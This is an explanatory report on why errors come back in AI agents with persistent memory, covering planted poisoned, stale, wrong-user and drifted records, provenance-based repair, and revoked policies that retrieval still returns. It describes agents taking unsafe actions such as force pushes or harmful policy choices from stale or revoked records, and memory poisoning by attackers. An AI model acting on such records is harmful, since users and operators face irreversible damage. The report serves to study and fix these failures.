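# Why errors return after repair in AI agents with persistent memory

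## What does an agent with memory store, and what can be repaired after an error?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It can look up an order, search for flights or edit a file by calling other software (its tools). The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers often attach a store of saved records that the agent can read days or months later. An agent with both tools and such a store is a stateful agent. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates the benefit of memory with a hypothetical debugging assistant that lacks it. Every Monday, the assistant has to relearn the layout of the codebase and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

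The drawback is that the store also keeps mistakes. Suppose a wrong record leads the agent to a wrong answer, the user objects, and the agent then answers correctly. Unless the record has been changed too, it will still be there in the next session, and the agent may give the same wrong answer again. Research on this problem is new, and most of the experiments date from 2026. It depends on a fairly exact picture of what such an agent does in a single turn.

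### One turn of a stateful agent

A turn begins when a user's message arrives. The agent searches its store for relevant records and adds them to the model's input. The model uses the message and the records to form a claim, an intermediate statement that later steps rely on, such as "the customer is asking about order ORD00169". It then plans, deciding whether the request needs a tool and what inputs to give it. If a tool is needed, the agent calls it and receives an observation, such as that the order has shipped. The model writes its answer from the claim, the records and the observation. Finally, in a step the user does not see, the agent decides what to save. It may write a new record, update or delete an old one, or consolidate several into one.

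Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their test agent this design in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, and their experiments provide much of the direct evidence on errors that return after repair. Their agent also labels each claim, plan, answer and saved record with its provenance, the identifiers of whatever it drew on. An agent without this instrumentation may not keep provenance.

Du writes the same loop more abstractly, as two equations:

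aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the language model π chooses an action a at step t based on the incoming message x, what the retrieval function R finds in the memory M, and the current goals g. In the second, an update function U produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the message, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Because memory appears in both equations, what the agent reads affects its actions, which in turn affect what it reads later. This is why Du warns that a single bad write can go on doing damage for many steps.

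### Context window, memory store and execution trace

A wrong statement can sit in several places, and a repair that clears one of them may leave the others as they were.

The context window is the text the model can use at one moment: its instructions, the recent conversation, retrieved records, its intermediate reasoning and tool outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this working memory as volatile and limited in capacity. An error that exists only in the context window disappears when its contents are discarded.

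An agent's memory store persists after the conversation ends. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, represents a stored record as a key, a value, a time, a scope and a provenance. The key might be "refund window" and the value "30 days", while the scope is the task or project the record applies to. Wang and colleagues add a status. A record is active if retrieval can still return it. Otherwise it is deleted, superseded by a newer record, or quarantined, meaning kept for audit but barred from retrieval. Peng and colleagues note that storing a record does not by itself establish that it is correct or still valid.

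Many records are derived memories, which the agent makes from other records rather than directly from a conversation. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three different days, and the agent condenses those corrections into a general record that the user prefers the day before the month. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) count summaries, cached tool outputs, learned skills and executable tool procedures among the derived memories of current agents. Each is a separate record with its own wording, so editing its source does not change it.

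The execution trace is the log of one run. It lists the memory reads, claims, plans, tool calls, observations, answers and memory writes in order, so an investigator can use it to work out which record led to which claim. Wang and colleagues' design keeps the trace separate from the store, but some agents don't separate the two. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose memory consisted entirely of logs of past runs, so a mistake in a log was also a mistake in the store.

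### The refund-window case

Wang and colleagues built 150 test cases in online shopping, travel booking and customer support, planted at least one faulty memory in each, and compared several ways of repairing the result. One case is simple enough to use as an example throughout this report.

A customer-support agent keeps a short summary of a customer's case. The summary correctly records that order ORD00169 has shipped and that the refund window is 30 days. An update then makes this summary inactive and replaces it with a new one in which the refund window is 45 days. The user asks for the order status and the refund window together, and tells the agent to use only its latest stored summary. The agent answers that the order has shipped and that the refund window is 45 days.

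Half of that answer is right. The agent retrieved the record the user asked for and reported its contents accurately, so the fault lies in the record. The damage extends beyond the answer, because later claims and memory writes in the same run also depended on the bad update. The researchers planted the 45-day figure, so the case can show how a fault spreads but not how often an agent would make this error on its own.

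### Four ways for a record to be wrong

These experiments use four types of planted fault: poisoned, stale, wrong-user and summary drift. Poisoning is the type most associated with attackers, but all four can occur without an attacker.

A poisoned record holds an adversarial or corrupted value. For example, a shopping agent's note that the user prefers black running shoes might become a note that the user prefers red ones. The change can be deliberate or accidental, and this is probably the closest category for mistakes that a memory system makes when it writes a record. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such mistakes, describes a user whose new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system extracted the record "dislikes parrots".

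A stale record was correct once but no longer is. In Wang and colleagues' travel example, the user announces a switch from economy to business class, but the update fails and the economy preference remains active. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which nobody announces the change. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions, months later, a leg broken at basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, yet this week's commute should not involve a bicycle. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this kind with three questions each, and the best model they evaluated handled 55.2% of the questions correctly.

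Records that no longer apply also seem to cause trouble in ordinary work. Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions between real users and coding agents and had a model look for chains in which earlier information led to a later action despite evidence against it, and the action had a visible consequence. The model proposed 60 chains, and 40 remained after a check of the cited turns and their order. These are candidates, as Peng and colleagues call them, because the check did not establish that the old information caused the failure.

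A wrong-user record belongs to somebody else, as when a travel agent's store for one customer contains another customer's wish for a hotel with an airport shuttle. This usually happens when several people share a store. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about patient records. One user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When a colleague later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, the agent silently applies the saved definition and wrongly returns 2. Before the definition was saved, it had correctly returned 0. Across three datasets, unfiltered sharing contaminated between 57% and 71% of the later runs. Yang and colleagues picked pairs of tasks in which the first could plausibly mislead the second, so these figures measure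 how susceptible the agent is, and everyday rates may be much lower.

Labelling each record with its owner does not reliably solve this. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) documents agents that acted on another person's preferences, such as one for business-class flights, even though those preferences were labelled with the user they came from and the agents were instructed to treat the current user's own preferences as authoritative.

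Finally, summary drift, the fault in the refund-window case, occurs when an agent condenses or rewrites its records and the new version no longer matches the old. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer has returned defective headphones and wants a refund, but in the drifted summary the customer is keeping the headphones and wants a replacement. Du describes a slower form, in which each round of summarising drops details that seldom come up. An instruction given on the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one round and be gone by the third.

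Zhang and colleagues measured how much harm rewriting alone can do. They took 19 abstract puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had the model revise a written set of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions always available. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles was 52.6%. When the model drew its lessons from the whole set in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100%. Both conditions used the same material, so the repeated rewriting appears to have caused the drop.

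These four labels describe how a record became wrong, which is seldom clear from its text. "Refund window: 45 days" would read the same whether a fraudster had planted it, the shop had since shortened the window, it came from another customer's file, or a summary had garbled it. But the correction depends on the cause. A stale record needs the newer value, a drifted summary needs to be rebuilt from its sources, and another customer's record may need no replacement.

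### What a repair can change

Once someone has noticed the 45-day answer, the agent can answer again. It can delete the 45-day summary, discard and redo the claims it built on that summary and the plans and tool calls that followed from them, and withdraw or rebuild memories derived from the summary. These are all the agent's own records. If the agent has already paid out a refund on day 40, no change to its memory brings the money back, and Wang and colleagues exclude such irreversible effects from what their method can undo.

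A good repair also preserves correct information. The faulty summary contained the correct order status as well as the wrong refund window, and the support records in the rest of the store were correct. Emptying the store would remove the 45-day figure, but it would also delete the customer's history.

Wang and colleagues treat the corrected answer, which they call recovery, separately from the repair of the agent's state. For the state they distinguish three levels:

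1. Removing the source fault. The 45-day summary leaves the active store.

2. Deactivating unsupported derived state. Claims that rest on the 45-day summary, with no independent evidence behind them, stop counting as evidence, and retrieval stops returning memories in the same position.

3. Preventing the failure from returning when the store is reused. The user asks the question again in a new session and the agent answers 30 days.

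Their own method targets recovery and the first two levels. They measure the third level separately by asking a fresh copy of the agent the last question, giving it access only to the repaired store.

A repair can succeed at the first two levels and still fail at the third. Deactivation covers only the derived state that the repair has identified, so any copy of the error that the search missed stays active. The correct fact may also be missing, because the bad update retired the 30-day summary, and deleting the 45-day summary does not by itself reactivate the older one. Unless the repair writes the correct figure back or another record contains it, an agent facing the same question next week will have neither figure.

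## Why does correcting the answer leave the error able to return?

An agent's answer is the last step in a chain that begins with a retrieved record, so changing the answer doesn't change the record. In the refund-window case, the user might object that the window is 30 days and the agent might apologise and change its answer to 30, but the summary in the store would still contain 45.

In Du's equations, the objection changes the agent's action at one step, but the next session starts from the memory M, which changes only through the update function U. If U writes nothing about the refund window and the same question comes up next week, the retrieval function R will search the same store and return the same summary. The model will probably give the same answer, although its output varies somewhat from run to run.

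The repair will look complete during the original conversation because the user's objection stays in the context window, where it can outweigh the summary. The agent may then answer "30 days" to every follow-up question, but only the summary remains after the conversation ends.

### How a correction gets lost on the way to the store

A correction can outlast the conversation if the update step saves it properly, but that step can fail in several ways. The agent may save nothing. It may save the opposite of what the user meant, as in the parrot example from *HaluMem*. It may write "refund window: 30 days" as a new record but leave the old one active, so that both are candidates at the next retrieval. Or it may save the correction with the wrong scope, for instance as a fact about one order when the user meant the shop's general policy.

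The scope problem can lead to many more wrong outcomes. Peng and colleagues built StateWise, which checks a coding agent's stored records before the agent acts and writes any confirmed correction back to the store. When they removed the step that ties each correction to a particular record and scope, the share of tasks with a correct outcome fell by 27.3 percentage points.

Blocking a bad action, like correcting a bad answer, doesn't fix the stored record that led to it. In one example, a record marks a branch of a code repository as unprotected, although the project has since protected it. The agent proposes a force push, which would overwrite the branch's history. A safeguard may stop the push, but the agent can propose it again in the next task because the record hasn't changed.

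Their audit of real coding sessions, which left 40 candidate chains after checking, suggests that agents also keep using old information when they have better information. The consequences included failed tasks, unsafe modifications and users having to correct the agent. The audit mainly covered one family of agents, and it followed turns within sessions, so some of the old information may have come from the conversation rather than a saved record.

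### One record, correct, corrupted or removed

Peng and colleagues also tested how much depends on a single record. They assembled 150 coding tasks for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The right outcome was a particular operation in 125 tasks and a safe stop in the other 25. They ran the tasks three ways, with one target record correct, corrupted and removed, and kept everything else the same, including the other records, the instructions, the starting files and the checks on the outcome.

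| Target record | Correct and safe outcome (150 tasks) | Operation completed (125 tasks) | Safe stop (25 tasks) | Unsafe action (150 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 25 of 25 | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 24 of 25 | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 24 of 25 | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 24 of 25 | 0.0% |

The safe-stop column is calculated from the two columns before it, and the counts here are converted from the other percentages. Corrupting the record cut completed operations from 96 to 34, and removing it restored only 10 of the 62 lost. Removal did prevent damage, since tasks with an unsafe action fell from 64 to 14, but tasks in which the agent failed without doing anything unsafe rose from 28 to 68. Removal mostly turned harmful failures into harmless ones because the agent still needed the missing fact to do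 the job, as it would if someone merely deleted the 45-day summary.

The last row shows a higher result than the first, so restoring the record cannot account for all of StateWise's gain. StateWise also questions a simulated developer when the evidence is insufficient, and it checks the revised action before the agent carries it out.

An agent with a missing or doubtful record may not find the right fact even when told to look. In a further comparison of 150 cases with wrong records, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect its current workspace and refresh what it knew. It did so in 105 cases, but only 42.0% of all outcomes were correct, and 15.3% of cases included an unsafe action. The reminder left the agent to choose what to inspect, and it apparently often missed the relevant fact.

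Human approval didn't help much either. When a developer had to approve each action, unsafe actions disappeared, but the agent completed only 23.2% of the required operations, slightly fewer than with no approval step. The agent can learn from a refusal that its plan is wrong, but not which record caused the error.

The researchers also ran 32 sequences of four related tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace between tasks so that only the memory store carried over. With a corrupted record and no repair, the agent completed none of the first tasks and 1.0% of the later ones. With StateWise, which saved its corrections, the agent completed 90.6% of the first tasks and 92.7% of the later ones, about as many as when the record was correct from the start.

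Another method tested on the same sequences has the agent ask the user for clarification when it is uncertain, but has no explicit step for saving a verified correction. It completed 9.4% of the first tasks and 6.2% of the later ones. This comes close to testing a correction that exists only in the conversation, but 9.4% is 3 tasks out of 32, so there were hardly any successful corrections to lose. The low later figure mostly reflects errors that the method never fixed. A cleaner test would start from tasks that the agent had got right after a user's correction.

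### What happens to a planted error

A memory store keeps changing as the agent merges new records into old ones, so a wrong record might disappear before anyone asks about it again. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted errors in the records that an agent had made from 20 sets of conversations, which run over many sessions and include images.

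Each test began with a question the agent could answer correctly from at most three turns of the conversation. The researchers then had a model rewrite the records of those turns. An omission removed the needed fact, and a distortion replaced it with a plausible wrong value. In one case, the user learned that placing a warehouse near airports and bonded zones can cut lead times by 20–40%. The omission replaced the percentage with "a significant amount". The researchers kept an edit if the target question could no longer be answered from the altered records but other questions about the same turns still could. They then replayed all the later merges and asked the target question again.

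Replaying a conversation introduces differences of its own, because every later call to the model has a slightly different input and the output is partly random. So Jiang and colleagues repeated each test with a control edit that changed no facts, usually by reversing the order of the sentences in a record. They subtracted the failures that occurred with the control edit and attributed only the remainder to the error.

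| | Omission | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 3% | 2% |
| Excess failures when no other evidence holds the fact | 59 points | 68 points |
| Excess failures when other evidence holds it | 5 points | 10 points |

Some errors vanished without repair, since a later merge can bring the right fact back, but most remained. Distortions were also hard to spot from the answer, because 97% of the wrong answers they produced quoted the faulty record as evidence. A user who asked the agent for its source would have seen an answer that appeared well supported.

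A further check linked most of the wrong answers to the errors planted in memory. For every type of planted error, the researchers took each answer that had become wrong, restored only the altered fact in the final memory and asked the question again. Of 267 wrong answers, 209 became correct. Another 55 were chance changes or had also occurred under the control edit, and 3 stayed wrong.

The bottom two rows of the table matter most for repair. A distorted record did little harm when another record or an image still held the true value, but a great deal when it was the only evidence. The refund-window case is the harmful kind because the bad update also retired the 30-day summary. However, these experiments planted one error at a time, so a false value that appears in several records may behave differently.

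Nobody corrects the agent in these conversations, so the figures show how long an uncorrected error lasts. Jiang and colleagues tested repairs separately, but they discarded each one before the next question, so they did not measure whether errors returned.

The argument about memory also applies to only some of the ordinary failures they analyzed. A version of their system running on a small model gave 467 wrong answers, and they could trace 394 of them to a stage by replacing that stage's output with a correct one. Only 28% of the traced failures began when the system wrote or updated a record, while 34% began in retrieval and 38% in the answering step. When a failure began in retrieval or answering, there may be no faulty record to repair. The agent may repeat these mistakes, but changing what it remembers is unlikely to fix them.

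### Failed attempts in the context window

An error can also persist within a single session. When an agent retries a failed task, the failed attempt, including its wrong claims and bad tool calls, usually stays in the context window as input to the next attempt.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a simple mathematical model of this effect, the context-contaminated restart model. A task consists of T steps, and the agent has to get every one of them right. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. Once an attempt has failed and remains in the context, each step of any later attempt fails with a higher probability, ε₁. If steps succeed or fail independently, the chances of completing a whole attempt are

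p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ for the first attempt, and

p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ for each retry.

To fail K times in a row, the agent must fail the first attempt, with probability 1 − p₀, and then K − 1 retries, each with probability 1 − p₁. The probability that it succeeds at some point within K attempts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

If the agent instead clears its context before every retry, each attempt has the same chance of success as the first, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ.

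Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an agent has a 5% chance of error at each step on its first attempt and a 15% chance on retries, when its failed attempts are still in context. These numbers are invented for illustration. The first attempt succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and each retry about 20% (0.85¹⁰), so the agent has about a 74% chance of succeeding within three attempts. If its context were cleared before each retry, keeping the error rate at 5%, that chance would be about 94%. Without clearing, the agent would need ten attempts to do as well. Tripling the error rate per step has such a large effect because an attempt succeeds only if all ten steps are correct.

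The formula follows from its assumptions, but the evidence for them is thin. Yang uses two published success rates for a coding agent from the company Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang interprets the shortfall as contamination and, assuming eight steps per task, calculates per-step error rates of 3.4% on the first attempt and 23.9% on retries.

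Only the two success rates were measured. Yang assumed the number of steps and chose the higher error rate to reproduce the 81.2%, so the model's near-perfect fit to that number doesn't test the model.

A rival explanation is that some issues are harder than others, and an agent that has failed an issue once has probably met a hard one. Yang's own comparison shows how large this effect can be. USEagent, another coding agent, solved 33.2% of issues at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, although it started each attempt afresh. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. The gap between 49.5% and 86.7% is about twice the size of Verdent's, and contamination cannot explain it because the context contained no earlier attempt. A proper test would have the same agent retry the same failed issues with and without the earlier attempt in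 its context.

A retry need not fail more often than a first attempt. An agent that recognises a failed attempt as a failure may learn from it what to avoid. Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down what went wrong and keeps the note, is built on this idea. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports that Reflexion averaged 52.9% success across nine settings. The same kind of agent without memory averaged 40.6%, as calculated from the paper's table. Whether a record of failure helps or hurts seems to depend on what the agent writes about the failure.

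### Persistence, recurrence and omission

Clearing the context gets rid of an error only if the agent hasn't already saved it. Some agents save a running summary, which they rewrite after every action using the previous summary and the latest observation. An error in one summary is therefore part of the input to the next.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) follows two false claims through one such agent's summaries. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described the pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims. In its next summary, the agent corrected its location but still described the pot as containing the substance.

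Nothing in the kitchen changed after that. The claim about the pot remained through several more rewrites, even though the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. Its wording eventually became ambiguous, and the claim later disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. The recorded location stayed correct for a while and then became wrong again.

Choi and colleagues use this example to separate three outcomes that are easy to confuse. An error persists when it stays in memory. It recurs when the memory has held the correct claim and then reverts to the wrong one. An omission leaves neither the false claim nor the true one in memory. The researchers chose this run after seeing it, so it shows that all three outcomes can happen but not how often.

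By these distinctions, the error in the refund-window case persisted rather than recurred. Correcting the answer interrupted the error's effects but left the wrong record in the store. If the agent tells the user "30 days" today and "45 days" next week, the user will reasonably think that the error has come back. For it to recur in Choi and colleagues' sense, someone would have to put the right figure into the store and some later process would have to change it back.

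A researcher who checks only whether "45 days" has gone from memory can also mistake omission for repair, because an agent that has lost all information about refunds will pass. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues argue that a reduction in persistent errors does not by itself show that a memory has improved, since the agent may have forgotten true facts along with false ones.

### Errors that later runs write down again

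A corrected error can return when the agent relearns it from its own behaviour. An agent might save the faulty rule that it can heat food without picking it up first. It follows the rule, and the log of that run contains the faulty action. Later, perhaps after someone has deleted the rule, the agent looks through its logs for lessons and writes a new version of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction.

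They tested whether agents do better without saved rules. Their agents worked through household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments, using three different language models, for nine settings in total. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The researchers compared agents that saved only logs of past runs, only rules and summaries drawn from those logs, or both. In a fourth design, which they call anti-persistence, the agent keeps the logs and their outcomes, draws guidance from them for the current task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards.

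After ten rounds, anti-persistence had the highest average success rate, at 59.9%. Agents with logs alone reached 53.5%, those with rules alone 49.0%, and those with both 49.3%. Adding saved rules to the logs lowered the average by about four points. The paper's title is a little stronger than this result, since all four designs beat agents with no memory, which averaged 40.6%.

A closer comparison kept the guidance and varied only what happened to it after the task:

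| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the guidance lowered success in all four settings, by far the most for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks. This could be because mistakes in saved rules build up, or for a more ordinary reason, such as old rules crowding out more relevant material at retrieval. None of these figures measures how often an agent repeated an error that its memory already contained.

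Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for reproduction more directly by tracing each new rule's ancestors, the saved rules that were in the agent's context during the runs from which it drew the new rule. They flagged a rule as suspect if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules with a suspect ancestor were suspect more often than those without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

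That association is weak evidence for inherited errors. An agent may retrieve some rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and its descendant look bad even if neither contained a mistake. The researchers also did not report how many rules were in each group and had not checked these totals against the underlying logs.

They did test the effect of wrong guidance on its own, by giving an agent prewritten skills for 30 tasks that involved operating apps. The agent succeeded on 40.0% of the tasks with correct skills, 23.0% with none and 20.0% with incorrect ones. The difference between having no skills and having incorrect ones is about one task in 30, so the experiment shows a clear benefit from correct skills and hardly any harm from wrong ones. It also ended before the agent could draw new rules from the runs that the wrong skills had influenced, and error reproduction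 depends on that step.

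## What survives when the faulty memory itself is deleted?

In the refund-window case, deleting the faulty record removes the 45-day summary but not what the agent had already made from it. Wang and colleagues traced the bad update forward through the log and the store and found 21 items that might depend on it. Five were memories, including the faulty summary. The other 16 were steps in the log: four memory reads, four claims, four answers, three memory writes and the update.

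When one record changes, everything derived from it needs repair, which Zhao and colleagues call the cascade update problem. The difficulty of the repair depends on what the agent made from the record.

### What an agent makes from a record

A faulty memory most immediately produces a claim, such as "the refund window is 45 days", which remains in the execution trace after the memory is deleted. The claim is harmless if nothing reads the trace again. But many agents put earlier turns back into the context window, and the step that saves new memories draws on claims made during the turn. The claim can therefore be saved as a new memory after the original is deleted.

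If a user deletes a preference, a summary may still contain it in different words, mixed in with facts worth keeping.

Agents also cache tool results to avoid repeating a call. If a faulty record supplied the input to that call, the cached result is an accurate answer to the wrong request. For example, a search for economy flights returns real flights, but they are no use to someone who wanted business class. In other cases, the cache holds a wrong result that the tool's provider has since corrected.

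A learned procedure is a written instruction or an executable sequence of tool calls. It can be hard to recognise as a descendant of a faulty memory because it may not state the fact it came from. For example, a support agent's saved routine might approve a return on day 40 without mentioning a refund window. Procedures also go out of date when a software provider changes its API, since the saved sequence still makes the old calls.

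Finally, a developer may fine-tune a model on the agent's past runs. This adjusts the model's numerical weights and spreads information from those runs across them, so there is no separate record to delete.

### Why the deletion stops at one record

A delete command removes the record with a given identifier, so a summary made from that record survives because it has a different identifier. Searching the store for "45 days" would find literal copies, but it would miss "about six weeks" and the routine that approves returns on day 40. It would also return unrelated records, such as one about a warranty that lasts 45 days.

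The more dependable approach is to save provenance links when the agent creates each record. Zhao and colleagues represent the store as a graph in which an influence edge runs from one artifact (their word for any stored item) to another that the agent made from it. If F is the set of faulty or outdated artifacts, the affected set is

C(F) = Reach(F; E),

which means F itself plus everything reachable from F along the influence edges E. Two records that merely resemble each other have no such edge between them.

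Missing links make this repair much less effective. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the influence links, their repair method left 17.7% of the affected artifacts available to the agent. Dropping 5% left 61.8%. The repair misses so many because one missing link hides everything beyond it. A chain of 19 links is broken about 17% of the time if each link has a 1% chance of being absent (1 − 0.99¹⁹), and about 62% of the time if the chance is 5%. The results therefore look like those of long chains with few alternative routes. The repair would miss fewer artifacts in stores with shorter chains.

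Wang and colleagues' method, dependency-guided rollback repair (rollback repair), relies on the same kind of links and doesn't infer any that the agent failed to save.

### An airline and a button label

Two of Wang and colleagues' cases show how an error persists after its source is deleted. In the first, a traveller asks which airline operates their confirmed flight. The correct answer is ANA. Another user's record lists the airline as corrected from ANA to Qantas, and the agent answers Qantas.

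The store also contained a summary of the booking. In the clean version, the summary listed flight F0028, ANA and a price of $275.99, but in the faulty run it listed Qantas as the airline. Two records therefore supported the wrong answer, and deleting the other user's record would have left the incorrect summary in place.

In LLM-judge repair, a language model reads the failed run and plans what to delete and redo. This fixed the immediate answer but missed the summary, and the error came back. Another method removed the summary but missed the original record. Emptying the store produced the right answer but deleted all 12 active memories. Rollback repair deleted the other user's record, replaced the summary with a correct one and kept the unrelated travel memories.

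The second case comes from a set of 50 tasks the researchers adapted from an existing memory benchmark. The agent has to name the button that appears at the top of an article in ServiceNow, a workplace software product, when a user opens the article from the search results. The button is labelled "Attach to Private Task", but the agent answers "Add to Private Task". Three records contain the wrong label: the raw evidence of what was on the page, a factual statement extracted from that evidence, and a compact answer ready for reuse.

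In this case, every repair method was told which three records were faulty. LLM-judge repair deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer, "Add to Private Task". With those records gone, the label probably came from claims or observations left over from the failed run. Emptying the memory store led to a different wrong answer, "Edit", because the agent had lost the context it needed. Rollback repair discarded two affected claims, looked up the page again and wrote three corrected records.

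In the ServiceNow case, if a detector had found only the compact answer, the other two records would still have supported the same mistake. These examples were chosen, so they don't show how often such duplicates occur.

### Six memory systems after a change

Zhao and colleagues tested whether six existing memory systems clean up descendants on their own. The systems were Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, TierMem, A-MEM and O-Mem, each with its own procedures for updating and retrieving records. The researchers took recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of tool use and one of long tasks that depend on earlier sessions. They then deleted a source, corrected it, or migrated a tool to a new interface.

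Leak is the percentage of artifacts in the affected set that the system can still serve to the agent afterwards. Stale use is the percentage of later action traces that use invalidated information. The ranges below cover all six systems and both benchmarks.

| Change | Leak | Stale use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 69.8–89.6% | 92.4–99.5% |
| Correction | 76.5–90.1% | 94.1–99.6% |
| Migration | 88.4–94.3% | 97.3–99.7% |

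Even in the best result, for Zep/Graphiti after a deletion, more than two-thirds of the affected artifacts stayed in service. Stale use is higher than leak in every row, probably because an action can draw on several artifacts and counts as stale use if any one of them is stale.

Stale use appears to be measured only over actions that depended on an affected artifact, since it is 100% when nobody repairs anything. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that almost everything these agents do after a change is wrong. Actions that depended on an affected artifact were uncommon. Withdrawing every affected artifact without replacing any lowered the researchers' 100-point task score by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Given how they define the score, that implies that only about 2% to 4.5% of tasks used an affected artifact.

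Zhao and colleagues' own method, MemoRepair, withdraws the whole affected set before rebuilding any of it, and it scored 0% on both measures. The design guarantees that score when the provenance is complete, so the result does not show how well the method would work on an agent with missing provenance links.

### Revoked records that come back

Some systems keep even the faulty memory itself. Many memory stores use soft revocation, which marks an outdated record invalid but keeps it, usually for later audits. This is safe if retrieval treats marked records as invalid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether this happens in five systems.

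They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked policy that permits something harmful and a current policy that forbids it. In one, the old policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release. They put both policies into the store, asked an ordinary question and passed the retrieved text to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In the direct version, they wrote the old record into the store in the system's own format, already revoked where the system allowed it. In the indirect version, they supplied plain text that described the change and left the system to identify what the change had replaced.

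| System | Direct version | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy in all 9 scenarios | Marked it revoked in 4 of 9 |
| mem0, default settings | Withheld it | Marked it in 0 of 9 |
| mem0, expiry filter switched off | Returned it in all 9 | Marked it in 0 of 9 |
| langmem and cognee | Deleted it | Marked it in 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Marked it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from the application |

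A revocation can fail because the system never records it, because the application has no access to it, or because retrieval does not apply it. According to the abstract, no system enforces revocation by default. That is too strong for the direct version, where mem0 withheld the record under its default settings. The body of the paper has the more accurate claim that none of the five systems enforces revocation in every case.

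Whenever the search returned the revoked policy, it ranked that policy above its replacement. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tend to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The agent received only the text of the two policies, without dates or status, so it had no good way to tell which was current. Across nine language models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the more capable models were not reliably safer.

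Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them reduced it to zero. In mem0 this filter is a single setting, but it can only exclude records that have been marked as revoked. That mark was often missing in the indirect version, which is closer to how a conversational agent learns that something has changed.

The researchers also built a guard that checks retrieved facts for incompatible values and withholds the older fact. When no dates were available, an early version inferred age from the order of the search results. On one store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict if it can't establish which is older. On Zep, the final version lowered unsafe actions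 only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials.

If a store only marked the 45-day summary as invalid, then, its developer might believe it gone while the agent could still retrieve it.

### Derived values with no faulty source

A derived memory can also become wrong when every record behind it is correct. Suppose an assistant stores that a user's important contacts are Ana, Ben and Chloé. It based this list on the calendar and the user's own rule that an important contact is someone they have met a certain number of times in a recent period. If the user later raises that number, the list may be wrong even though every calendar entry is still right, so there is no faulty record to delete.

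In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such values. They simulated a year of email, messages, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes for each of 20 invented people. From each year, the memory derived 48 values. Six, including the important contacts, had to be computed using the person's definitions, and the other 42 were facts read from the records. The researchers then revised or deleted some records, or changed some definitions, and checked which stored values were still correct.

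They separate noticing a change from producing the right new value. Among the values that should have changed, let m be the share that the memory failed to invalidate, r the share of re-derived values that are correct, and a the share of the remaining values that are correct anyway. Overall accuracy on the changed values is then

(1 − m)r + ma.

Different failures can produce nearly the same score. After definitions changed, a memory system that never detected the changes got 7.5% of the affected definition-based values right. Another system detected nearly every change and had its language model derive the values again, but got 6.7% right. Better detection didn't help because the model, Qwen3.5-9B, could not do the computation. When exact code did the computation instead, the second system got all of these values right.

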